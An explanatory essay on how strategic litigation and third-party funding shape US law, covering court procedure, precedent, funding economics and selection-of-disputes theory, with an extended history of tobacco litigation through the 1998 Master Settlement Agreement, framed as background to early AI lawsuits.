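# Strategic Litigation and Third-Party Funding in the Making of Early AI Law

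## How a lawsuit makes law, and who decides which ones are brought

Strategic litigation means bringing, defending or settling lawsuits to change or preserve a legal rule, as well as to win the case at hand. Third-party funding means that someone other than the parties or their lawyers pays for a case. The two often go together because a lawsuit that could settle an open legal question tends to cost more than an injured person can afford. In the United States, both have shaped the law on tobacco, privacy and the early internet. Since 2024, people have brought a growing number of suits against artificial intelligence companies, and Congress has enacted no general rules on who pays when an AI system does harm.

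American judges make law when they decide disputes. A decision that explains why one side wins can set a precedent, which is binding if later courts must follow it and persuasive if they may choose to be guided by it. Judges answer only the questions that a plaintiff (the person or company that sues) brings against a defendant, and only if the two sides do not settle first. The people who choose and pay for lawsuits, and the companies that choose which ones to settle, therefore have considerable influence over which rules judges make.

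### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins with a complaint. According to the U.S. Courts' guide *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff uses it to describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it and ask for a remedy, such as money or an order to stop doing something. The defendant can answer the allegations one by one. It can also file a motion asking the judge to rule against the plaintiff because, as the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Civil Actions* puts it, "some legal principle" stands in the way. The usual form is the motion to dismiss, which California calls a demurrer. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. This is the first real test of a new kind of claim. For example, a judge can often consider whether software counts as a "product" before anyone has called a witness.

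If the claim survives, the two sides enter discovery, in which each must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. Discovery is usually the most expensive stage, and it can embarrass a company. Either side may then ask for summary judgment. According to a flow chart from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, the judge can end the case without a trial if no facts that matter to the outcome are in dispute. Otherwise a jury (or a judge, if both sides give up the jury) decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not, and how much the defendant owes. The loser may appeal.

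Federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, but only 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%.

The timing of appeals also affects which questions reach the appeals courts. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal at once, because the dismissal is a final decision. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally has to wait until the case is over. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) describes one exception, in which the trial judge certifies that the order turns on a controlling question of law on which there is real room for disagreement, and the appeals court can then choose to hear the appeal early. As a result, appeals courts will often first consider a novel claim in a case that the plaintiff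 lost quickly. A plaintiff who defeats the motion goes on to discovery with more bargaining power in settlement talks, and if the case settles, no appeals court rules on the question.

### Which rulings bind later courts

A federal trial judge's ruling is not binding precedent in another district, in the same district, or even for the same judge in a different case, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), quoting a standard treatise.

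The thirteen courts of appeals, one level up, are the lowest federal courts that set binding precedent. Twelve of them cover regions called circuits. When a three-judge panel publishes a decision on a question of federal law, every federal trial court in the circuit must follow it, as must later panels of the same appeals court, until a larger panel, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. The Ninth Circuit covers California and eight other western states, so a single panel there can set the federal rule for the trial courts where OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are based. The Supreme Court rarely steps in, and until it does, the appeals courts are free to disagree with one another. It decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, according to a Congressional Research Service report. The same report lists 97 decisions from 2025 that created or widened a disagreement between appeals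 courts and still stood in July 2026.

Even an appeal usually sets no precedent. Appeals courts label most of their decisions "unpublished", which now means non-precedential, since anyone can read them online. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Is Unpublished Unequal?*, put the share at more than 87% over five years and note that the reasoning in these decisions is typically brief. The share was 85.9% in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Type of Opinion or Order Filed in Cases Terminated on the Merits*. That year the regional circuits published 3,420 opinions, fewer than one for every hundred civil cases the trial courts closed, even counting opinions in criminal appeals and appeals from government agencies.

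State courts have their own hierarchy, which matters more than the federal one for injury claims. Claims about negligence and defective products rest mostly on state law, and each state's supreme court has the final say on its own state's law. A federal court can hear such a claim when the parties come from different states, but it must apply the state's law as best it can, and its interpretation does not bind state courts. An early federal ruling that a chatbot maker owes its users a duty of care would therefore leave the question open in state courts.

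Rulings that don't bind other courts can still change what later cases are worth. When one trial judge refuses to dismiss a new kind of claim, other judges can borrow from the opinion, and lawyers with the same claim in another court can expect a better offer. A jury verdict contains no reasoning to borrow, only an answer and a sum of money, so it influences the value of later claims. Courts often gather thousands of suits over one product before a single judge in a coordinated proceeding (an MDL in the federal courts, a JCCP in California's). That judge may hold a few bellwether trials, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate the value of the remaining cases, though the verdicts may mislead them. *The Verdict Valuation Paradox* (2023), from the economic consultancy Brattle, warns that the few cases that reach a verdict are not a representative sample. Lawyers who expect one large settlement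 also have a reason to recruit claims for it, so the later claims can differ materially from the earlier ones.

A settlement is a private contract and creates no legal rule, but lawyers who do the same work talk to each other. Galanter (1974), in *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead*, reported having heard that settlements in car-accident cases had "a kind of precedent value" among the people who handled them. When chance makes a case moot before a higher court can review it, the U.S. Supreme Court ordinarily vacates the ruling below. A party that settles gives up its claim to have the ruling vacated, as the Court repeated in *Camreta*. A company that fears a bad precedent therefore does better to settle before the appeals court rules.

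### Four ways to pay, and the old ban on three of them

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Plaintiffs without money have long relied mainly on the contingency fee, under which the lawyer takes a share of any recovery and nothing if the case fails. The share is usually one-third, according to Klerman and Lee's 2025 review of settlement research, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. The law firm is in effect investing in the case, and it turns down most of the cases it is offered, as investors do with proposals.

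In litigation funding, an outside investor advances money for a lawsuit or to a law firm in return for part of the proceeds. *Third-Party Litigation Funding in the U.S., UK, and EU* (Miller, Provance and Stride, 2026) describes deals for a single case, deals for a portfolio of cases in which the winners cover the losers, and credit facilities that a firm draws on as its cases advance. Some contracts give the funder a say over strategy or settlement. Miller and her co-authors are alarmed by these arrangements, as might be expected, since they defend companies for a living and their publisher, the Washington Legal Foundation, campaigns for business. But one of their observations is useful even to readers who don't share their alarm. They call funders "strategic gatekeepers" who back the claims they think will pay, and so help to decide which questions reach a court. They cite a 2024 estimate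 that American litigation funding was a $16.1 billion industry.

An ideological funder, such as a campaign group, a foundation or one rich person, wants a rule or an outcome and can do without a profit. The classic American example is the NAACP, the civil rights organisation whose lawyers spent decades bringing cases against racial segregation. Such a funder looks for a test case, a lawsuit whose facts suit the legal question it wants answered. Federal courts require standing, a concrete injury that the plaintiff has suffered or imminently faces, so the funder has to find an injured person and keep that person willing to pursue the case. This dependence is a weakness because the client, not the funder, has the right to decide whether to settle, and a generous offer can end a test case shortly before it would have made law.

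Government lawyers are the remaining group. A state attorney general can sue under consumer protection statutes, seek penalties without signing up injured clients, and pay for the case from the state budget. If the budget is too small, the state can hire private firms on a contingency fee, which combines the state's legal powers with the firms' capital and willingness to take risks.

For centuries the common law forbade much private support for other people's lawsuits. Maintenance was the offence of supporting another person's lawsuit without good reason, and champerty was doing so for a share of the proceeds. The medieval fear was that powerful men would back doubtful claims to land and use their influence to win them. A contingency fee fits the definition of champerty quite well, so American states had to make an exception for it, mostly during the nineteenth century. Donor-funded litigation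 gained protection in 1963, when the Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Button* that Virginia could not use its rules against stirring up lawsuits to stop the NAACP from sponsoring cases, because the First Amendment protects that kind of litigation as political expression.

Investors had to wait longer before they could legally fund lawsuits. England abolished champerty as a crime and a civil wrong in 1967, but American states have lifted their bans one at a time, and some still keep a version. Minnesota's Supreme Court abolished the state's ban in 2020 in *Maslowski v. Prospect Funding Partners*, a dispute over a funding contract that an injured woman had signed. Miller and colleagues, citing *Maslowski*, point out that even where the ban is gone, a judge may refuse to enforce a contract that gives the funder undue control over the case or its settlement.

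### When a case is worth bringing

A contingency-fee firm deciding whether to take a case can start from one line of arithmetic:

fee share × chance of winning × damages > cost of the case

In a hypothetical case, a law firm's fee is 40% of any damages, its chance of winning is 25%, and the case will cost it $3 million in experts, documents and lawyers' time. The firm expects to earn ten cents for every dollar of damages (40% × 25%), so the damages must exceed $30 million for it to make a profit. A family with a $5 million loss and a good argument on an open legal question will not find a lawyer on these terms. Much of the problem is the low chance of winning, which is low because the question is open. If an earlier ruling had settled the law in the family's favour and raised the chance to 75%, a claim of just over $10 million would be enough.

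A law firm can afford to bring smaller claims when many people have the same complaint. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 1,000 people do, that one $3 million investigation serves all of them, and that each claim needs another $20,000 of individual work. The cost per claim falls to $23,000, and the firm needs damages of only $230,000 per claim. With 100 clients, it would need $500,000. This partly explains why law firms advertise for clients with the same injury from the same product. But if all 1,000 claims depend on one legal question, the firm still has a 75% chance of losing its whole $23 million, so it has good reason to test a few cases first and to seek outside funding.

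Statutory damages are sums per violation fixed by law, which a plaintiff can recover without proving the size of the loss. At $1,000 a violation, 30,000 violations produce the $30 million that the firm needs, even if no victim could show any monetary harm. In a class action the judge sets the fee, and at 25% the firm would need 48,000 violations. A service with ten million users could face a nominal liability of $10 billion. Whenever a new technology affects many people slightly, lawyers will look for a statute that provides such damages, and they may stretch an old one to cover the technology.

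An outside investor raises the damages needed to justify a case still further. Suppose the investor puts up the whole $3 million and wants to get back, on average, $1.50 for each dollar advanced. With a 25% chance of winning, the investor needs $18 million from a win, six times the advance, to make up for the three cases in four that return nothing. If that money comes out of the lawyers' 40%, damages must reach $45 million before the firm earns anything. At even odds, the investor needs only $9 million from a win, which requires damages of $22.5 million. An investor who looks at one case at a time therefore has a reason to prefer settled law and large defendants to novel questions. This preference is weaker for a fund with a portfolio, which can carry a few long shots among safer cases. A long shot is also more attractive when a win would raise the value of other claims the fund already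 owns.

A donor adds to the left-hand side the chance of getting the rule multiplied by the rule's value to the donor. The chance of getting the rule is lower than the chance of winning, because many victories never produce a published appeal. Suppose the damages are $10 million, which gives the firm an expected $1 million against a cost of $3 million. A foundation values the precedent at $20 million and puts the chance of obtaining it at one in eight, so its expected value is $2.5 million. Together they would pay up to $3.5 million, and the case goes ahead. The foundation's support lowers the damages needed to bring the case from $30 million to $5 million. A foundation that valued the rule at $24 million or more would bring the case even for no damages, and would not want it to settle, because a settlement sets no precedent.

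### The defendant's side of the sum

A company facing thousands of claims also has a financial stake in the rule a case sets. Suppose 2,000 similar claims are waiting behind the current case, and each would settle for $100,000 while the law is unclear. If an appeals court ruled against the company, each would settle for $300,000, adding $400 million to the total. If the court ruled in its favour, each would settle for $20,000, saving the company $160 million.

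Now two plaintiffs come forward. Each claims $10 million with a 25% chance of success, and each case would cost the company $1 million to defend, so if it ignored precedent, the company would pay up to $3.5 million to settle either one. Alice's facts are terrible for the company. Fighting her carries a 10% chance of the bad precedent and almost no chance of a good one. That adds $40 million to the expected cost of a fight, so the company would rationally pay her up to $43.5 million for a claim with an expected value of $2.5 million. Bob's facts are weak on the legal question, though a jury might like him. Fighting him carries a 30% chance of the good precedent, which adds $48 million in expected value, and a 5% chance of the bad one, which subtracts $20 million. The company should therefore fight Bob even if he would settle for very little. It settles with Alice under a confidentiality agreement,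 and any precedent comes from Bob's case.

The sum leaves out that if word of Alice's payment gets out, the other 2,000 plaintiffs will raise their demands and more people will sue. A company that expects this may prefer to fight every claim, as the tobacco companies did for decades.

Carmakers in the 1950s and 1960s provide a real example. Congress had given car dealers the right to sue a manufacturer that cancelled their franchise in bad faith, but nobody yet knew what "good faith" required. Stewart Macaulay, a law professor who studied these disputes, found that the manufacturers wanted guidelines for future dealings and had legal staffs to pay anyway. In a passage quoted by Galanter, he wrote that a manufacturer could afford to spend, for example, $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case that would have settled for $10,000. It could settle with the dealers who had good facts and take the others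 to judgment and appeal. Each dealer wanted money more than a precedent, and a dealer's lawyer on a contingency fee could spend only limited time on each case. As a result, the courts saw a series of cases that suited the manufacturers.

### Galanter's repeat players

Galanter made this pattern into a general theory. He placed litigants on a scale from "one-shotters" to "repeat players". One-shotters, such as divorcing spouses and accident victims, go to court rarely. Repeat players, such as insurance companies, have had many similar cases, expect more, and have little at stake in any one of them. Galanter noted that repeat players are not always rich, and one-shotters are not always poor.

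Galanter argued that repeat players have several advantages. They write the contracts and keep the records before any dispute arises, they know the specialists and the court staff, and they can gamble on one case because they average their results over hundreds. The advantage that matters most for making law is that they can "play for rules". A one-shotter with a lot at stake in one case should gladly give up the chance of making good law for more money today. A repeat player can give up money today for a good rule, so it settles where it expects an unfavourable rule and litigates, or appeals, where it expects a good one. Galanter concluded that precedent should come to favour repeat players over time, even if every judge is impartial.

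His example was the federal government. The Solicitor General, who decides which of the government's defeats to appeal to the Supreme Court, approved appeals in about a tenth of the cases where they were possible, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought.

Galanter qualified this argument heavily. He wrote that most litigation involves no disagreement about the rule, and that judges' training and preferences also shape doctrine. A favourable rule may also change little in practice if nobody has the money to enforce it.

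There is less evidence for the theory than its fame suggests. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* summarises studies in which governments generally did better in court than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. Galanter would expect that order, but it would also appear if money buys better lawyers, or if governments and businesses bring stronger cases. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's article and the research it inspired, maintained that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing itself was important. The carmakers' story is good evidence that the strategy exists, but its success rate is much harder to measure because confidential settlements hide the cases one would need to count.

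His categories also need adjusting for modern mass litigation. An injured user who sues a technology company is a one-shotter, but a law firm with 3,000 such clients and the fund that lends to it are repeat players. Both can litigate for favorable rules, though a client's right to settle limits them.

### Priest and Klein on which disputes get litigated

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used a mathematical model to study the same problem and found a different kind of bias. In the model, as Klerman and Lee explain it, every dispute lies on a line according to how badly the defendant behaved. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the dispute lies. The legal standard is a point on the line, and plaintiffs win every dispute to its right. Both sides know where the standard is, but each estimates the dispute's position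 with some random error and uses that estimate to work out the probability that the plaintiff will win.

The plaintiff will accept no less than the expected award minus the cost of going to trial, and the defendant will pay no more than the expected award plus its own cost. They go to trial if the lowest sum the plaintiff would take is above the highest the defendant would pay. Rearranged, the condition is:

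Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake. In a hypothetical case with $1 million at stake and a trial that costs the two sides $200,000 more than a settlement, the plaintiff's estimate has to exceed the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points for the case to go to trial.

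Such gaps arise mainly in close cases. If the plaintiff's estimate of the facts falls on the legal standard, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation less favorable to the plaintiff puts that chance at 16%, and with a gap of 34 points they go to trial. If both estimates shift another two standard deviations in the defendant's favor, the chances fall to about 2% and 0.1%. The parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but their odds now differ by only about two points, so they settle. Disputes that reach judgment should therefore cluster around the legal standard, and as the parties' predictions become more accurate, plaintiffs' share of wins at trial should approach 50%, wherever the standard is.

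That prediction holds only when both sides have the same amount at stake. Suppose a loss would cost the defendant three times the damages, because other claims would follow. The case with estimates of 50% and 16% now settles, because the plaintiff expects to win $500,000 before costs, the defendant expects to lose $480,000, and the $20,000 difference is much less than the $200,000 they save by avoiding trial. The cases that still go to trial are those the defendant is fairly confident of winning. With unequal stakes, Priest and Klein's model therefore leads to much the same conclusion as Galanter's work.

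The basic claim, that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes, has held up well. The best test that Klerman and Lee report comes from medical malpractice. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and claims without one 23% of the time. Klerman's study of thirteenth-century English prosecutions used a period when judges began taking jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found guilt in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. Stronger claims were therefore more likely to settle in the malpractice study but more likely to be litigated in the medieval one, so knowing that a sample is biased is not enough to know the direction of the bias.

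The theory's more exact predictions have done worse. Most studies find that plaintiffs do not win half of all trials. Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* provides the best evidence for the 50% prediction, finding win rates close to 50% in the kinds of case that rarely go to trial and far from 50% in other kinds. Judges also end many cases on motions, whereas Priest and Klein assumed that nearly every case without a trial had settled. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, which suggests that the parties predict outcomes much less accurately than the theory requires. The effect of unequal stakes looks weak so far. One study found that plaintiffs won 3.8 percentage points less often when defendants had more to lose, a result of borderline statistical significance. The same pattern can arise when defendants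 know more than plaintiffs about their own conduct and settle the cases in which they know they are liable.

One data set raises doubts even about the basic claim. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), by Eric Helland with Klerman and Lee themselves, used confidential closing statements that lawyers in New York City had to file. Average settlements were very close to average court awards, counting losses as zero, and the spread was similar too. Perhaps selection by value is small in ordinary injury cases. The paper also showed that adjusted versions of the standard models could fit the same figures. These findings do not settle the question for strategic litigation, in which a few well-resourced parties handle unusual cases with the resulting legal rule in mind, because an average over thousands of accident claims could easily miss such cases.

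### How litigants move the law

Economists have built theories of legal change on these ideas, and Rubin (1998) traces their development in *Judge Made Law*. The early theories were optimistic. Rubin argued in 1977 that an inefficient legal rule costs one side more than it gains the other, so the losing side has a reason to keep challenging it. Over time, such rules should attract more lawsuits and be overturned more often. William Landes and Richard Posner replied that a challenge can fail and leave the inefficient precedent stronger. Jack Hirshleifer raised a deeper objection in 1982, that pressure on a rule comes from whoever can most easily organise and pay for litigation, and nothing guarantees that this group wants an efficient rule.

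Martin Bailey and Rubin turned Hirshleifer's point into a formal model of interest groups in 1994. In a companion paper that year, they applied the idea to tort law, the law of injuries, and argued that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped its modern form. An accident victim cares about one claim. A manufacturer cares about the rule, but it can also protect itself in other ways, such as raising prices or changing the product. Plaintiffs' lawyers are repeat players in Galanter's sense. They appear in court constantly, can choose which client's case to push, and gain from every rule that lets more people sue or recover more.

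A group that wants a legal rule can sue or lobby for it, and Rubin works out in *Litigation versus Legislation* when it will do each. Lobbying becomes more attractive as the group's voting strength grows and lobbying gets cheaper. Litigation becomes more attractive when trials are cheap, judges are willing to change precedents, and the group is often in court anyway.

The main rival account focuses on judges. *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer 2007) models appellate judges who replace old rules with ones they prefer, even though doing so is something of a burden to them. The resulting law is unstable and seldom settles on efficient rules, and the selection of disputes does not change that. This seriously challenges the view that funders determine the law, but it is less of a challenge to the more modest claim that litigants influence which questions come up, on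 what facts and in what order. The order may matter in itself. Lewis Kornhauser, whose work Rubin also reviews, showed that except under implausible conditions, the state of the law depends on the sequence in which courts hear disputes. Two states could start with the same statutes and like-minded judges and still end up with different rules because their courts heard the same disputes in a different order.

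## Tobacco: decades of lost suits, then the states sue

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies paid them no damages. In 1997 and 1998 the same companies agreed to pay the fifty states about $246 billion. The legal rules had changed little, but the states had richer lawyers, a different kind of claim and copies of the companies' documents.

### Individual suits, 1954 to 1965

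In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely read periodical in the country, published an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The first authoritative laboratory studies linking smoking to lung cancer followed soon after. Injury lawyers began suing on behalf of smokers with lung cancer, one client at a time. They paid the costs themselves in the hope of a share of the damages. Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, counts more than 200 such claims up to the early 1990s, none of them successful.

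In the earliest cases, the tobacco companies could argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but once the danger was public, they could argue that smokers had chosen to take the risk. The Surgeon General's 1964 report made this second defense easier, and Congress made it easier still in 1965 by requiring a health warning on every cigarette packet.

The tobacco companies also outspent their opponents. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) reports that the companies made each suit as expensive as possible and never offered a settlement. Paying one smoker would have encouraged others to sue, and a lawyer with one dying client could seldom expect to earn back the cost of such a suit.

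A campaigner who sought no damages arguably achieved more than any of these plaintiffs. In 1967, in response to the campaigner's public interest challenge, the Federal Communications Commission required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to broadcast anti-smoking messages too. A federal appeals court upheld the policy the next year in *Banzhaf v. FCC*. According to Rabin, the industry feared these messages so much that it soon supported a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising.

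### *Cipollone*: one verdict and a $3.5 million bill

In the spring of 1983, three New Jersey law firms agreed to work together on smokers' lawsuits. They filed eight, all on contingency, and the clients paid none of the expenses. The lead plaintiff was Rose Cipollone, who had started smoking at 16 and now had lung cancer. She and her husband sued three manufacturers that August, and she died the following year.

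The first big dispute was over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The companies argued that Congress had written the only warning they had to give, so no state jury could punish them for failing to give a better one. The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, disagreed. The companies got permission to appeal early, and in 1986 the Third Circuit ruled largely in their favour. Sarokin then had to limit most of the claims to the companies' conduct before 1966, when the warning label became compulsory.

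The trial lasted four months in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms’ Trial to Continue* reported that, partway through, Sarokin found enough evidence for the jury to decide whether the manufacturers had conspired to hide the dangers of smoking, with results he called "devastating". The jury rejected the conspiracy claim. It decided that Liggett, one of the three manufacturers, had failed to warn smokers before 1966 and had broken the safety promises in its advertisements. But it held Rose Cipollone 80% responsible for her own illness because she had knowingly run the risk, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for his own losses. According to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*, no smoker had won a trial before. In 1990 the Third Circuit ordered a new trial on several issues.

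By then other courts had disagreed about preemption, and the U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992). The Court held that the 1965 statute preempted no damages suits. The broader wording of a 1969 statute preempted claims that later advertising or promotion should have included more or clearer warnings, and claims that the advertising had neutralised the official warning. Smokers could still sue for broken promises, deliberate fraud and conspiracy. Only four justices took this middle position on the 1969 statute. Three thought that it preempted none of the claims and two thought that it preempted all of them, so seven justices voted to allow the claims that survived and six voted to bar the claims that failed. Twelve state attorneys general, led by Minnesota's, had filed an amicus brief (an argument from non-parties) supporting the family.

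After the ruling, smokers could still sue over advertising from before 1969, or over a failure to warn by means other than advertising. Rustad (2001) therefore overstates the ruling's effect in *Smoke Signals from Private Attorneys General in Mega Social Policy Cases*, which says it eliminated failure-to-warn claims against the industry. But the best remaining claims concerned conduct more than twenty years old or required proof of fraud.

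*Smith v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1993), a New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division ruling in another of the eight cases, records how much work and money the litigation had taken. Across the eight cases, the companies' lawyers spent 222 days questioning factual witnesses under oath, and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent 80. The two sides filed more than 100 motions in *Cipollone* alone. The plaintiffs' firms estimated that its trial and appeals had cost them over $650,000 in cash and $2.9 million in lawyers' and paralegals' time. Their agreement with Doris Smith, the client in *Smith*, let them deduct expenses from any award and then take a third of the first $250,000, with smaller shares above that. Under those terms, expenses would have used up the whole *Cipollone* verdict, leaving nothing for the client and no fee for the lawyers.

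Smith's family said that the firms had never expected one case to pay for itself and had planned to win once, then collect settlements in the others. If so, the plan depended on the companies abandoning their policy of never settling, which they did not intend to do. In April 1988, during the *Cipollone* trial, the R.J. Reynolds lawyer J. Michael Jordan wrote a memo about nine California cases that the plaintiffs had dropped. Paraphrasing General Patton, he explained that the company had won them "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money. In *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey quoted the memo and said that the attitude, if Jordan had described it correctly, was intolerable.

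In late 1992 Budd Larner, the firm that had done most of the work on *Haines*, asked to withdraw because it no longer expected any award to cover its costs. The judge refused, reasoning that a firm that accepts a high fee when a gamble succeeds cannot abandon the client when it fails. In *Smith* the trial judge released the lawyers, but the appeals court reversed his order and sent the question back. The firms could leave only if they showed that the likely damages, discounted by the chance of winning them, were substantially less than the cost of continuing. Law firms make the same calculation before they accept a case. A national clearinghouse for tobacco lawyers had already looked for someone to take over Smith's case and found nobody, even though the firms had given up any claim to be repaid. The Cipollone family eventually dropped its suit.

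### The *Castano* class

In the early 1990s, evidence began to emerge that the companies had concealed what they knew about the health risks and had aimed their marketing at teenagers. A paralegal at a Louisville law firm that represented the manufacturer Brown & Williamson supplied some of it by leaking the company's papers. According to The Texas Lawbook, the leak was a lucky break for the plaintiffs. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published studies of the papers in July 1995.

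Successful injury lawyers who had avoided tobacco now became interested, and many of them could afford to sue. A consortium of their firms filed *Castano* in a Louisiana federal court as a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The proposed class was everyone in the United States who had become dependent on nicotine since 1943, perhaps 40 million people. The lawyers claimed for addiction itself and left out cancer. This suited the new evidence that companies had manipulated nicotine levels. It also helped the lawyers answer the companies' favourite defence, that smokers chose to smoke, because an addicted smoker has much less choice.

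The trial judge allowed the class to proceed on two questions, whether the companies had behaved wrongfully and whether they owed punitive damages. The Fifth Circuit reversed him in *Castano v. American Tobacco Co* (1996). It held that he had not examined how the laws of the fifty states differed, or how a trial would work when each smoker had relied on different statements and borne a different share of the blame. It also called the claim an "immature tort", because no American court had ever tried a case for addiction as an injury, and reasoned that without some individual verdicts nobody could tell which questions the smokers had in common. The judges also worried that a class this large would put "insurmountable pressure on defendants to settle", even if the claim was weak.

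The plaintiffs replied that individual suits were hopeless because the companies outspent everyone. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, saying that a consortium of well-financed lawyers could learn over time to beat the companies. That was optimistic after *Cipollone*, though these firms were much richer than the three that had handled that case in New Jersey.

Rabin wonders why such experienced lawyers invested so heavily in a case that a conservative appeals court was likely to stop. He speculates that they were making a high-stakes bet that the trial judge's approval would frighten the companies into settling before the appeal. The lawyers blamed their defeat on the differences between state laws and filed a series of single-state class actions, known as "sons of *Castano*". Kearns (1999), in *Decertification of Statewide Tobacco Class Actions*, argued that these faced the same obstacles as the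 national class, and the courts mostly agreed. An unrelated group of lawyers in Florida did get a class to trial and won $144.8 billion in punitive damages, but the state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006.

### Mississippi sues for its own money

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued the tobacco companies for what the state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. When a smoker sued, the companies' lawyers could ask why he had ignored the warning on the packet. That argument did not fit the state, which had paid the hospital bills because its health programme covered poor patients however they had become ill. Moore therefore relied mainly on unjust enrichment rather than bringing an ordinary product liability claim on smokers' behalf. He argued that the companies had kept the profits from their misconduct and left taxpayers to bear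 the cost, so they should pay the taxpayers back.

Rabin thinks the states' unjust enrichment theory was weak. The companies' enrichment was unjust only if they, and not the smokers, were legally responsible for the illness, so the smokers' choice to smoke should have become an issue again. Economists added that smokers already paid cigarette taxes, and some argued that smokers saved governments money by dying early. No one knew how the courts would rule on these objections. Florida and Massachusetts reduced the uncertainty by passing statutes that specifically authorised recovery of health costs.

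The states also had a new way to pay for their suits. They hired private law firms on contingency fees, and the firms advanced the costs. An attorney general would normally have needed money from the legislature for such a large lawsuit, and the tobacco industry had friends there. Contingency contracts avoided the need for a legislative vote. Rustad, an enthusiast for trial lawyers, writes that firms financed the tobacco suits with their earnings from asbestos litigation. He also repeats questions that the law professor Deborah Hensler had raised about the arrangement, including whether private lawyers working for profit should be making public policy.

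The economics of the state suits were quite different from those of *Cipollone*. Suppose a state claims $2 billion and its lawyers would receive 10%, but have only a 5% chance of winning. They could still justify spending $10 million, nearly three times what *Cipollone* had cost in cash and time. The tobacco companies could not expect to exhaust a law firm that had a claim of that size and a fortune from asbestos litigation.

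The companies' united front broke in March 1996, when Bennett LeBow, who controlled Liggett's parent company, agreed to settle *Castano* and, within two days, the suits of five states. A year later he settled with 22 states, and Liggett promised to warn on its packets that smoking is addictive. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* found that the settlements eventually destroyed a great deal of wealth across the industry, while LeBow's shareholders did very well. The other manufacturers wanted to keep refusing to pay any plaintiff, but LeBow evidently found settling more profitable.

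Forty states had sued by the summer of 1997, and the companies had to worry that at least one judge or jury would accept the new theory. If they had a 95% chance of winning each of forty independent cases, they would have only a 13% chance of winning them all. The real cases were not independent, since they used the same evidence and similar theories. The companies settled separately with the four states closest to trial, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, for a total of about $40 billion over twenty-five years.

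### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the companies and the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, worth $206 billion. It ended the companies' liability to those states but left individual smokers free to sue. The companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards, limit brand-name sponsorship of events and accept other restrictions on marketing to young people. Some of these terms went further than a legislature could have gone. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down several of Massachusetts's restrictions on outdoor tobacco advertising, partly on free speech grounds.

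An earlier proposal, which failed in Congress, had included penalties if teenage smoking did not fall on schedule and had accepted the Food and Drug Administration's authority over tobacco. The final agreement had neither. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no such authority under existing law, and Congress did not grant it until 2009.

In December 1998 arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to the lawyers who had represented Mississippi, Florida and Texas. The tobacco companies were to pay this in instalments, on top of the money for the states. Many critics complained that the lawyers were the settlement's main beneficiaries, and Rabin thought the complaint had some justification. The law firms had taken a real risk on an untested theory, but they would very likely have accepted the work for a tenth of the money.

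### Prices, smoking and where the money went

*Does Mass Product Tort Litigation Facilitate or Hinder Social Legislative Reform* (Quinn 2012) opens its account of the debate over such suits with Moore's claim that the settlement was "the most historic public health agreement in history". The measured effects are more modest. Rabin reports an estimate that the payments raised the price of a packet by 39 cents. Companies passed the cost on to smokers, who by then were increasingly poor and received no compensation under the agreement.

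Higher prices reduce smoking. *The association between smoking behaviors and prices and taxes per cigarette pack* found that from 2000 to 2019, the share of people who smoked was 0.52 percentage points lower when prices were $1 higher. At that rate, 39 cents would account for about 0.2 points. Adult smoking fell by nearly 12 points, from 23.2% in 2000 to 11.5% in 2021, according to *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*.

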